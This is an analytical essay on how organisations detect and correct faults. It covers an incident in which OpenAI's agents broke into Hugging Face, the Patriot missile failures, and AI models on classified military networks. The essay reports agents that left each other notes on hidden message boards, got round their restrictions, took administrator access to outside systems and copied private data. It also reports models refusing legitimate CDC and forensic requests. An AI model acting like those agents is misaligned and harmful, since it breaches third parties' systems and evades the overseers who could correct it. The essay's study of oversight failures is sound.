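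OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation within six hours of the alert on 19 July and had blocked all new runs by the next day. This was too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which the agents had carried out six to eight days earlier, though a delay of hours would be excellent for correcting a chatbot's irritating tone. At one point, the agents had gone from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several parts in less than 13 hours.

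The alert of 19 July was also partly luck, because it concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI considers separate from the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, suggests that OpenAI might never have noticed if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face. This is probably too pessimistic, because Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server, but OpenAI would then have learned of its error from Hugging Face.

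### Why controlling every machine was not enough

OpenAI staff twice saw agents using the message board, but this information did not reach the leaders who handled the incident when the shared service went down in July. Those leaders did not know about the board or understand what communication between the agents meant, and they saw the incident as a security fault in one piece of software. By contrast, the people who launched the sycophantic ChatGPT update in April 2025 had heard from testers that something felt off.

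OpenAI's documents differ slightly on how bad this was. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the shorter public account, says that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says "could". The commentary notes the difference and calls the failure to pass on what staff knew the most alarming part of the affair. Staff probably stayed silent partly because they were used to models cheating. OpenAI describes preventing cheating as a constant effort, and a few agents leaving each other notes may have looked like one more case. Each team saw only part of the problem, which was serious because of how the parts fitted together.

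The leaders then fixed the wrong problem. OpenAI rebuilt the service within about six hours of opening the incident, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaw they had used. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. But agents were back on the internet less than two days later and had a new message board the same day.

OpenAI had restored the service to a safe state, but the research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board was open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during training. It also found cases in which training had rewarded agents for accessing things outside their task. Rolling back a server does not remove a tendency that a model has already learned in training. To remove it, OpenAI would probably have had to return to a version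 of the model from before May or train it differently. It eventually withdrew the model. The repair had also ended the outage, which was the only symptom that had got the leaders' attention. This is close to Wentworth's worry about corrections that leave the hidden part of a problem in place.

OpenAI also had no control over systems outside its own network. Besides Hugging Face, the agents got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that the agents had used during the incident. None of the people affected had agreed to take part in a test. The harm happened during the evaluation, so the check that developers usually put between evaluation and deployment could not have prevented it.

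OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The next day it acknowledged that it had deliberately left the safeguards described in that account off for the evaluation. OpenAI had learned that persistent models will look for ways round their restrictions. It had applied this lesson to staff use of the model but not to the evaluation, which gave persistent models a strong incentive to get round restrictions.

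### What could be restored

The damage to credentials and software was mostly reversible. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the flaws that had let the agents in. It found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or published software. An agent proposed a change to private source code, but the change never reached a product. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems and started rebuilding the part of its infrastructure they had taken over.

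Restoration still took work, and the safety filters on other companies' models made it harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran a model with published weights on its own machines and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

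Nobody can reverse the copying of data. The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and private files from another cybersecurity benchmark, including one of 731 megabytes. They also placed some private material in public datasets. They had encrypted at least one archive before uploading it, which limits who could have read it. But even if a public copy is deleted, someone may already have downloaded it. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had not explained what happened to the data and credentials, including what anyone had kept and where it went. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

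### OpenAI's response

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. One reason was the incident, and the other was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical.

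These were real gates, and they cost OpenAI money. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. The delay to research may well have cost more, though OpenAI has not given a figure.

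The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity that its monitoring system flags as serious misbehaviour, unless they can establish that the flag is a false alarm. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the flag, and they then have another 30 minutes to check. Under this rule, staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule also allows about an hour from flag to pause, whereas 22 days passed between the on-call staff's decision and the alert that finally led to action.

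OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an attack it had already studied in detail and used to improve its monitors. The next failure may look different, as OpenAI acknowledges.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the measures were "probably enough to prevent the current generation of agents from causing harm" if OpenAI implemented them well. He was less sure that OpenAI could keep pace with more capable models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, another safety organisation, pointed out that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company's pause is sincere.

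An independent investigation covered only part of what happened. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the agent records they examined date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators did not examine the training incidents in May or OpenAI's own investigation, so outsiders have not checked OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May.

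The disclosure did help other developers learn. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Government overseers also began asking questions. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

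OpenAI had not disclosed everything, however. In early September, outside researchers published a report on about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had seen roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not made this public (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had kept quiet for weeks. OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, but nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable record of the messages that agents exchanged on its internal service in May and June.

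## Patriot missile defence, 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and, since upgrades in the late 1980s, at short-range ballistic missiles. Its main contractor is Raytheon. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came close to iterative deployment. It used the Patriot against a kind of target the system had never faced in combat, collected information from users and intelligence sources, and changed the software six times during the conflict. One change corrected a fault in how the computer handled time. It reached Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 26 February 1991, the day after an Iraqi missile that the Patriot there had failed to engage killed 28 American soldiers.

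In 2003, Patriot units in the invasion of Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Years earlier, tests and exercises had exposed most of the weaknesses that led to these deaths.

### A rounding error that grew with time

The Army designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. It expected crews to move often and to run the system for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia the batteries (units with a radar, a control station and eight launchers) stayed in place and ran for days. Their targets were Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about 3,750 miles per hour. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated how this change of use led to the failure and reported its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

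When the radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses its speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then processes only signals from a limited area around that position, called the range gate. If it detects an object inside the gate, it confirms the target as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile.

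The prediction needs the time in seconds, but the Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer worked with only 24 binary digits, so each tick came out about 0.0000000954 seconds too short. Therefore:

clock error = hours running × 36,000 ticks per hour × 0.0000000954 seconds

After 8 hours this gives 288,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.0275 seconds. After 100 hours it gives 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.343 seconds. To find how far the gate has moved, multiply the error by the target's speed. GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second:

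| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres | About 250% |

The Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%. Alpha Battery, which guarded the Dhahran air base, had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate was off by about five times the limit.

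### Fifteen days to deliver a correction

US commanders chose not to use their portable data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after 8 hours. Its staff confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, and said new software was coming. The Scud hit the barracks on 25 February, and the software arrived the next day.

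The correction lag was therefore 15 days. Engineers needed five of those days to change and release the software, and Army officials blamed the other ten on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) that the Army also gave the upgrade too little priority because its specialists doubted that anyone would run a Patriot for so long without restarting it.

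Restarting the system would have been enough, because it set the clock back to zero and took only 60 to 90 seconds. The Israeli figures showed how often crews needed to do it, since a gate that shifts 20% in 8 hours will shift 50% in 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never used the data to work out this limit, and the warning of 21 February didn't specify how long a "very long" run was. That message, sent four days before the attack, could have included a clear instruction to restart every few hours. The delay in correcting the fault was decisive, but much of it was avoidable because the Army had a temporary fix that needed no transport.

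Nobody at Dhahran could have fixed the fault once the attack began. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reports that the battalion's commander, Major Larry Hollars, grew worried as he watched the Scud come within about 20 miles of the air base. A Scud covers that distance in about 20 seconds, which is less time than a restart takes.

GAO's findings explain why Alpha Battery did not fire, but a Patriot with an accurate clock might still have missed. Whether firing would have saved the 28 soldiers depends on how often Patriots hit Scuds, and the evidence on that is poor.

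### The case for fielding it early

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had only a handful of PAC-2s, the interceptor missiles it had adapted for use against ballistic missiles. Factories began making them around the clock. Iraq went on to fire Scuds at cities in Israel and Saudi Arabia as well as at troops, and waiting for thorough tests would have left all of them without this defence. (The Pentagon's 2026 case for adopting AI quickly also rests on the cost of delay.)

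A missile defence that fails to intercept also leaves people about as safe as they would have been without it. The soldiers at Dhahran would have been no safer if the Army had kept its Patriots at home. So even a low interception rate could justify fielding the system, as long as it did little harm itself and did not lead people to neglect other protection.

The Patriot's success rate in the Gulf War was low, but how low is still disputed. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, who had served on an American Physical Society panel, reviewed the debate in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999). They estimate that Patriots engaged about 44 Scuds, 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia. The Army lowered its claimed success rate twice in little more than a year. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) separated the engagements with strong evidence of a kill from those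 with weaker evidence. According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, relied heavily on 140 television videos to conclude that the Patriot had destroyed no warheads.

| Estimate | Success rate | Out of about 44 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Army, March 1991 | 96% | 42 |
| Army, May 1991 | 69% | 30 |
| Army, April 1992 | 59% | 26 |
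| GAO, strong evidence only | About 9% | 4 |
| GAO, strong or weaker evidence | About 25% | 11 |
| Israeli studies, as officials later described them | At most one or two kills | Israel only |
| Postol | No warheads destroyed | 0 |

The 9% is only the share of cases with strong evidence, though people sometimes quote it as the interception rate. The true rate could be higher or lower. The Army's higher figures rest on weak evidence. Without the missing recorders, the Army had no continuous record of the engagements. In Saudi Arabia a single engineer examined the impact sites for about a third of them, days or weeks later, when people had often filled in the craters. Army officials scored the results with technical support from Raytheon. A flash in the sky didn't prove a hit, because a Patriot that failed to find its target blew itself up as a safety measure.

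Sullivan and colleagues found most of the technical objections to Postol's video analysis unconvincing, though they made no estimate of their own. Postol had also found that ground damage in Israel was greater after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the Patriots increased the damage, but it is hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate.

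This evidence only weakly supports the decision to field the Patriot. The danger was real, and even four interceptions might have saved many lives if the missiles were heading for crowded places, but the evidence doesn't establish that the Patriot did save many lives. The emergency also didn't justify leaving recorders off every US battery, because trying them on one battery would have tested the fear that they could shut the system down. The few recordings the Israelis made were enough to reveal the clock fault.

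### The aircraft shot down in 2003

The Army believed that the Patriot had succeeded in 1991. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, writes that self-congratulation then led to complacency and to unwarranted trust in the system's automatic mode. In this mode, a Patriot fires unless a person stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode it fires only when a person authorises it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But the Patriot's new role of stopping ballistic missiles required more automation, because they arrive too fast for people to control each step.

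In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes:

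- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them. The investigators thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The aircraft did not answer the Patriot's IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. Its IFF equipment had probably lost power, a fault the cockpit warning might not show.
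- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air traffic.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what looked like a missile coming straight at them. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004), so the rules themselves needed correcting.

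A British officer soon announced that the Americans had revised their rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", according to UPI (2003). On 25 March another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery but hurt nobody.

The Army also told batteries to leave the system in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that people could check again before anything fired. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the next shootdown. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer meant only for the battery to prepare, but once the launchers were ready, the automatic system fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker and instead found a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White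 was flying back to an aircraft carrier.

US Central Command gave a somewhat different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It concluded that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles after the centre and two batteries had all mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Each became more confident because the others agreed. Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the batteries' errors had a common cause, so the agreement was very weak evidence that the aircraft was a missile.

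### What tests and exercises had shown

Three weeks after White's death, UPI published a history of earlier warnings. In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, Patriot batteries "fired" half the time when friendly aircraft strayed into their zones with IFF and radio jammed, and 6% of the time with IFF working. A 1993 test in crowded airspace also produced unacceptably high levels of simulated friendly fire. A 1995 paper on simulated engagements estimated that waiting 60 seconds before firing would cut friendly fire by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through. The paper shows that people had studied the problem closely enough to propose a specific change, though waiting would not have suited every case. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them and had only about a minute to respond.

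Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot's computer misclassifying what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct the errors, and instructors did not teach crews about them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF system had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem never gained enough support for a lasting fix.

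Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. The Army fixes the requirements, the contractor builds the system, and operators test it near the end, when redesigning it is slow and expensive. This helps explain why faults stayed in the software, but not why crews didn't hear about them, since changing what crews are taught is much easier than changing a missile system. Hawley better explains why crews weren't told. He argues that the Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and says one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He is not a neutral judge of his own prediction, but the exercises and tests support him.

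In the terms used for the ChatGPT update, detection had worked, since people had noticed the errors and often traced them to a cause, but the correction lag lasted years. The Army kept the Patriot in service throughout, and nobody had to show that the known faults were under control before it was used against ballistic missiles as well as aircraft.

### Why crews trusted the computer

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare error could produce a substantial share of the targets. A crew deciding whether to fire needed to know what share of engagements were mistakes,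 yet the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

Crews were also badly prepared to question the automatic system. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. Hawley found that the Army put inexperienced people in key positions and judged crews by how well they performed routine drills. Supervising an automatic system is hard even for experts, because little happens until a decision becomes urgent. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

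In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army could still say that a human was in control of the Patriot, since someone was sitting at the controls.

### The cost of correcting it

The argument from wartime need was stronger in 2003, because the Patriot was much better at stopping missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriots were defending. Patriots engaged all nine, certainly or almost certainly stopped eight and probably stopped the other, and none of the nine killed anyone. These missiles were easier targets in some respects than the Scuds of 1991, because they were slower and did not break up in flight. Still, if each would otherwise have killed at least one person on average, the Patriot saved more people than the three it killed.

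The Army could have reduced the risk of those three deaths with little loss of protection by narrowing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, supplying the missing IFF codes and training crews honestly about known faults. It had 12 years between the wars to make such changes, so it could not use the urgency of 1990 as an excuse.

Restricting the Patriot during the war was harder. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that approval, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, the Patriot wasn't needed to stop any more ballistic missiles. Unlike OpenAI's return to an older version of ChatGPT, this rollback could have led to deaths.

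More careful corrections took longer. The Army added checks on decisions to fire, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

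## Language models on classified military networks, 2024 to 2026

The Army ran the Patriot's tests, held the accident reports and could ask its contractor to change the software, but it still took years to act on what it knew. Commercial language models on classified networks add another difficulty, because the company that can correct the model may not be able to see how it is used, and the people who see its errors have to keep them secret.

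### How Claude reached classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. The Pentagon uses it through other companies' platforms, chiefly the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir owns and licenses to the military. Maven combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web with AI tools that recommend targets (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran.

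Anthropic and the government later litigated this arrangement in two courts. The undisputed history comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, from March 2025. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it obtained an agreement worth up to $200 million.

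Anthropic's rules for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans. In the case of weapons, Anthropic was in effect withholding Claude because it judged the model unready, and the Pentagon did not accept that a supplier should make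 that decision.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with saboteurs in mind, or use emergency powers to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. Within hours, OpenAI had its own agreement with the Pentagon.

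### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

That afternoon Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would let the company build its own safety stack, meaning the filters, monitors and rules that a developer puts around a model. He said that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. Goldman (2026) reported this in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, relying on a person at the meeting and a written summary.

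The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract excerpts it printed allow all lawful purposes, and they forbid the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

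For the remaining risks, OpenAI relies on running the models only in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This is reasonable for drones that lose their connection, but a model in the cloud can still recommend a target to someone who approves it without really checking, which is the problem Hawley described among Patriot crews.

Critics immediately found gaps in the text. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. On 2 March OpenAI announced two additional clauses that bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services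 without a new agreement.

Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement. He wrote that "we will continue to learn and refine as we go," as with everything OpenAI does through iterative deployment (quoted in PC Gamer's *'We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday'*, 2026).

In context, Altman was talking about the contract's protection of civil liberties, and public feedback on the contract had just worked fairly well. OpenAI had released some of the text, readers had found faults in it, and the parties had changed it within three days. Readers could find the faults because the text was public, but they cannot read what a model tells an intelligence analyst, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI can learn from classified use in the same way. Altman said in the same post that the technology "just isn't ready" for many things, and that OpenAI would work through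 them slowly with the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon's preference for speed

In a strategy memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) had already told its leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

The memo describes a form of learning by deploying. Hegseth wanted continuous experiments in the field, feedback from operators "within days not years", and updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not in a statute. Within 180 days, every Pentagon contract for AI services had to permit "any lawful use".

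Delay can lead to deaths in a war, as the Army could fairly argue about the Patriot in 1990. But the memo doesn't estimate either risk, and which is greater surely depends on the task. A model that drafts supply requests can be wrong fairly often before people are worse off than they would be without it. The memo applies the same ranking to targeting, where one error may kill dozens of people.

The 30-day limit leaves time for some faults to show up among civilian users. OpenAI had removed the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 five days after its release began, so a military deployment in the third week would have avoided it. The milder sycophancy in the version OpenAI restored went unrecognised for about a month or more, and could easily have reached military users. Civilian use would not reveal faults that appear only in military tasks, however long the Pentagon waited.

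### Who can perform each step

Anthropic and OpenAI describe very different positions for the developer:

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms, in secure government systems | The cloud only |
| Whether the developer can see prompts | No | OpenAI has not spelled this out, but says it can check that its limits hold |
| Monitoring | A tool records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
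| Power to change or stop a deployed model | None | OpenAI says it fully controls the safety stack |
| Developer's staff | Cleared engineers, only where the Pentagon gives them access | Cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Evidence | Sworn declarations, unrebutted in the District Court | OpenAI's own account and a few contract excerpts |

(A classifier, in this setting, is a program that sorts prompts or answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones.)

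The Pentagon decides whether to release new Claude models on its classified networks. Its staff and the cloud providers test each model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. If Altman described the terms correctly to his staff, OpenAI has more control because it chooses which models to deploy and where.

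Observing Claude's errors on classified military networks depends almost entirely on the operator. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, and the monitoring tool cannot intervene. Survivors of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had no way to know whether a model had contributed to it.

Operators notice when a model refuses to answer, and in a civilian agency the developer can find out too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude was rejecting some of its prompts. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it.

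A confident wrong answer is harder to spot, and the court record suggests that few such errors are reported to Anthropic. The company's head of public sector work testified that, apart from the argument over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback" on Claude's performance from government customers. Anthropic offered this as proof of good service, and Claude may well have performed well, but no language model makes zero errors over two years of intelligence and planning work. Users either corrected the errors themselves, did not notice them, or had no good way to report them, so Anthropic learned little from classified use about where its model goes wrong.

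To trace the cause of an error, someone needs the prompt, the answer, what was true and what the operator did next. For Claude on Maven, these may be spread among Palantir, the cloud provider and a military unit. Anthropic can ask for them, but asking has become risky. In the memo justifying the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had put the question to a software vendor. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or objected to it on moral or legal grounds. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. If the question was about Claude's ability, it was one a developer should ask. Other suppliers will have noticed that the Pentagon treated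 it as evidence of hostility.

**Correction.** Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model. To correct a fault, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon then tests and installs in place of the old one. The correction lag is therefore long, and the government now distrusts the process. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it could not, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might slip something harmful into a new version.

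OpenAI can update its classifiers much sooner. They are useful for blocking forbidden requests, but they would rarely catch a mistaken summary of an intercepted message, because a classifier usually has no more access to the facts than the model does.

The Pentagon also controls how widely the models are used. The January memo calls for measures of speed, usage and "mission impact" to guide future spending, but not for a count of errors. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to put products from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on its secret and more highly classified networks "for lawful operational use". Its announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, supports the expansion by reporting that GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users in five months and cut many tasks from months to days. The announcement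 doesn't report any errors those users found.

### What is public about OpenAI's safeguards

The evidence about Anthropic's lack of access is unusually good. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had "no back door or remote kill switch", and its executives swore to the details. Anthropic and the Pentagon had equally strong, opposing interests in this claim, because the Pentagon was accusing the company of being able to sabotage operations. Michael filed a declaration in the appeals court claiming that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. But in the California case, the government offered no evidence against Anthropic's account and eventually stated that real-time access was not its "true concern". The District Court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

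No opponent has tested OpenAI's account in this way. The company has published about 260 words of contract text, including the amendment, covering permitted and forbidden uses. The cloud-only design, the safety stack and the cleared staff appear only in OpenAI's description of the agreement, so outsiders can't tell what the Pentagon must do if a filter blocks something it wants. OpenAI also wrote that its design "will enable" it to verify its limits independently, but the system was not yet in use, so this promise is little evidence of what the monitors have seen since.

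Tillipman notes that OpenAI had not identified the type of contract it signed, which determines what either side can do in a dispute. OpenAI says the agreement holds the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood in February 2026, even if the government later loosens them. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere refers to "applicable law", which could mean the law at the time of use.

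Tillipman considers the safety stack OpenAI's most meaningful protection because it could stop a forbidden use as it happens. But the contract permits any lawful use, and the January memo calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. If the safety stack blocks a lawful request, either the block or the demand for unrestricted lawful use has to be dropped. Altman's remarks to his staff suggest that the safeguard depends on OpenAI's bargaining power. He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

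### Why contract remedies come too late

Tillipman mainly argues that a contract cannot prevent the conduct it forbids. Under the standard federal procurement rules, a contractor who disagrees with the government must usually keep performing the contract and seek relief afterwards, generally in money. Many of the AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement outside those rules, where remedies exist only if the parties negotiated them. If the model reaches the military through a company like Palantir, the developer's rights may depend on a separate commercial contract. The government decides what counts as lawful and acts on its decision, while any dispute may take months or years to resolve.

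OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement in response to a breach. Tillipman replies that the conduct would already have occurred by then. Termination also may not be possible. She cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic tried to withdraw it, the administration would use its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

The courts are unlikely to act faster. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that one reason was the court's reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Judges would probably be at least as reluctant to interfere with targeting.

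The wording of OpenAI's amendment is also a problem, because it forbids *intentional* domestic surveillance without a public definition of surveillance. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and it returns detailed profiles of 40 Americans. Those people lose the same privacy however officials describe the task, but on Tillipman's reading, compliance could depend on that description.

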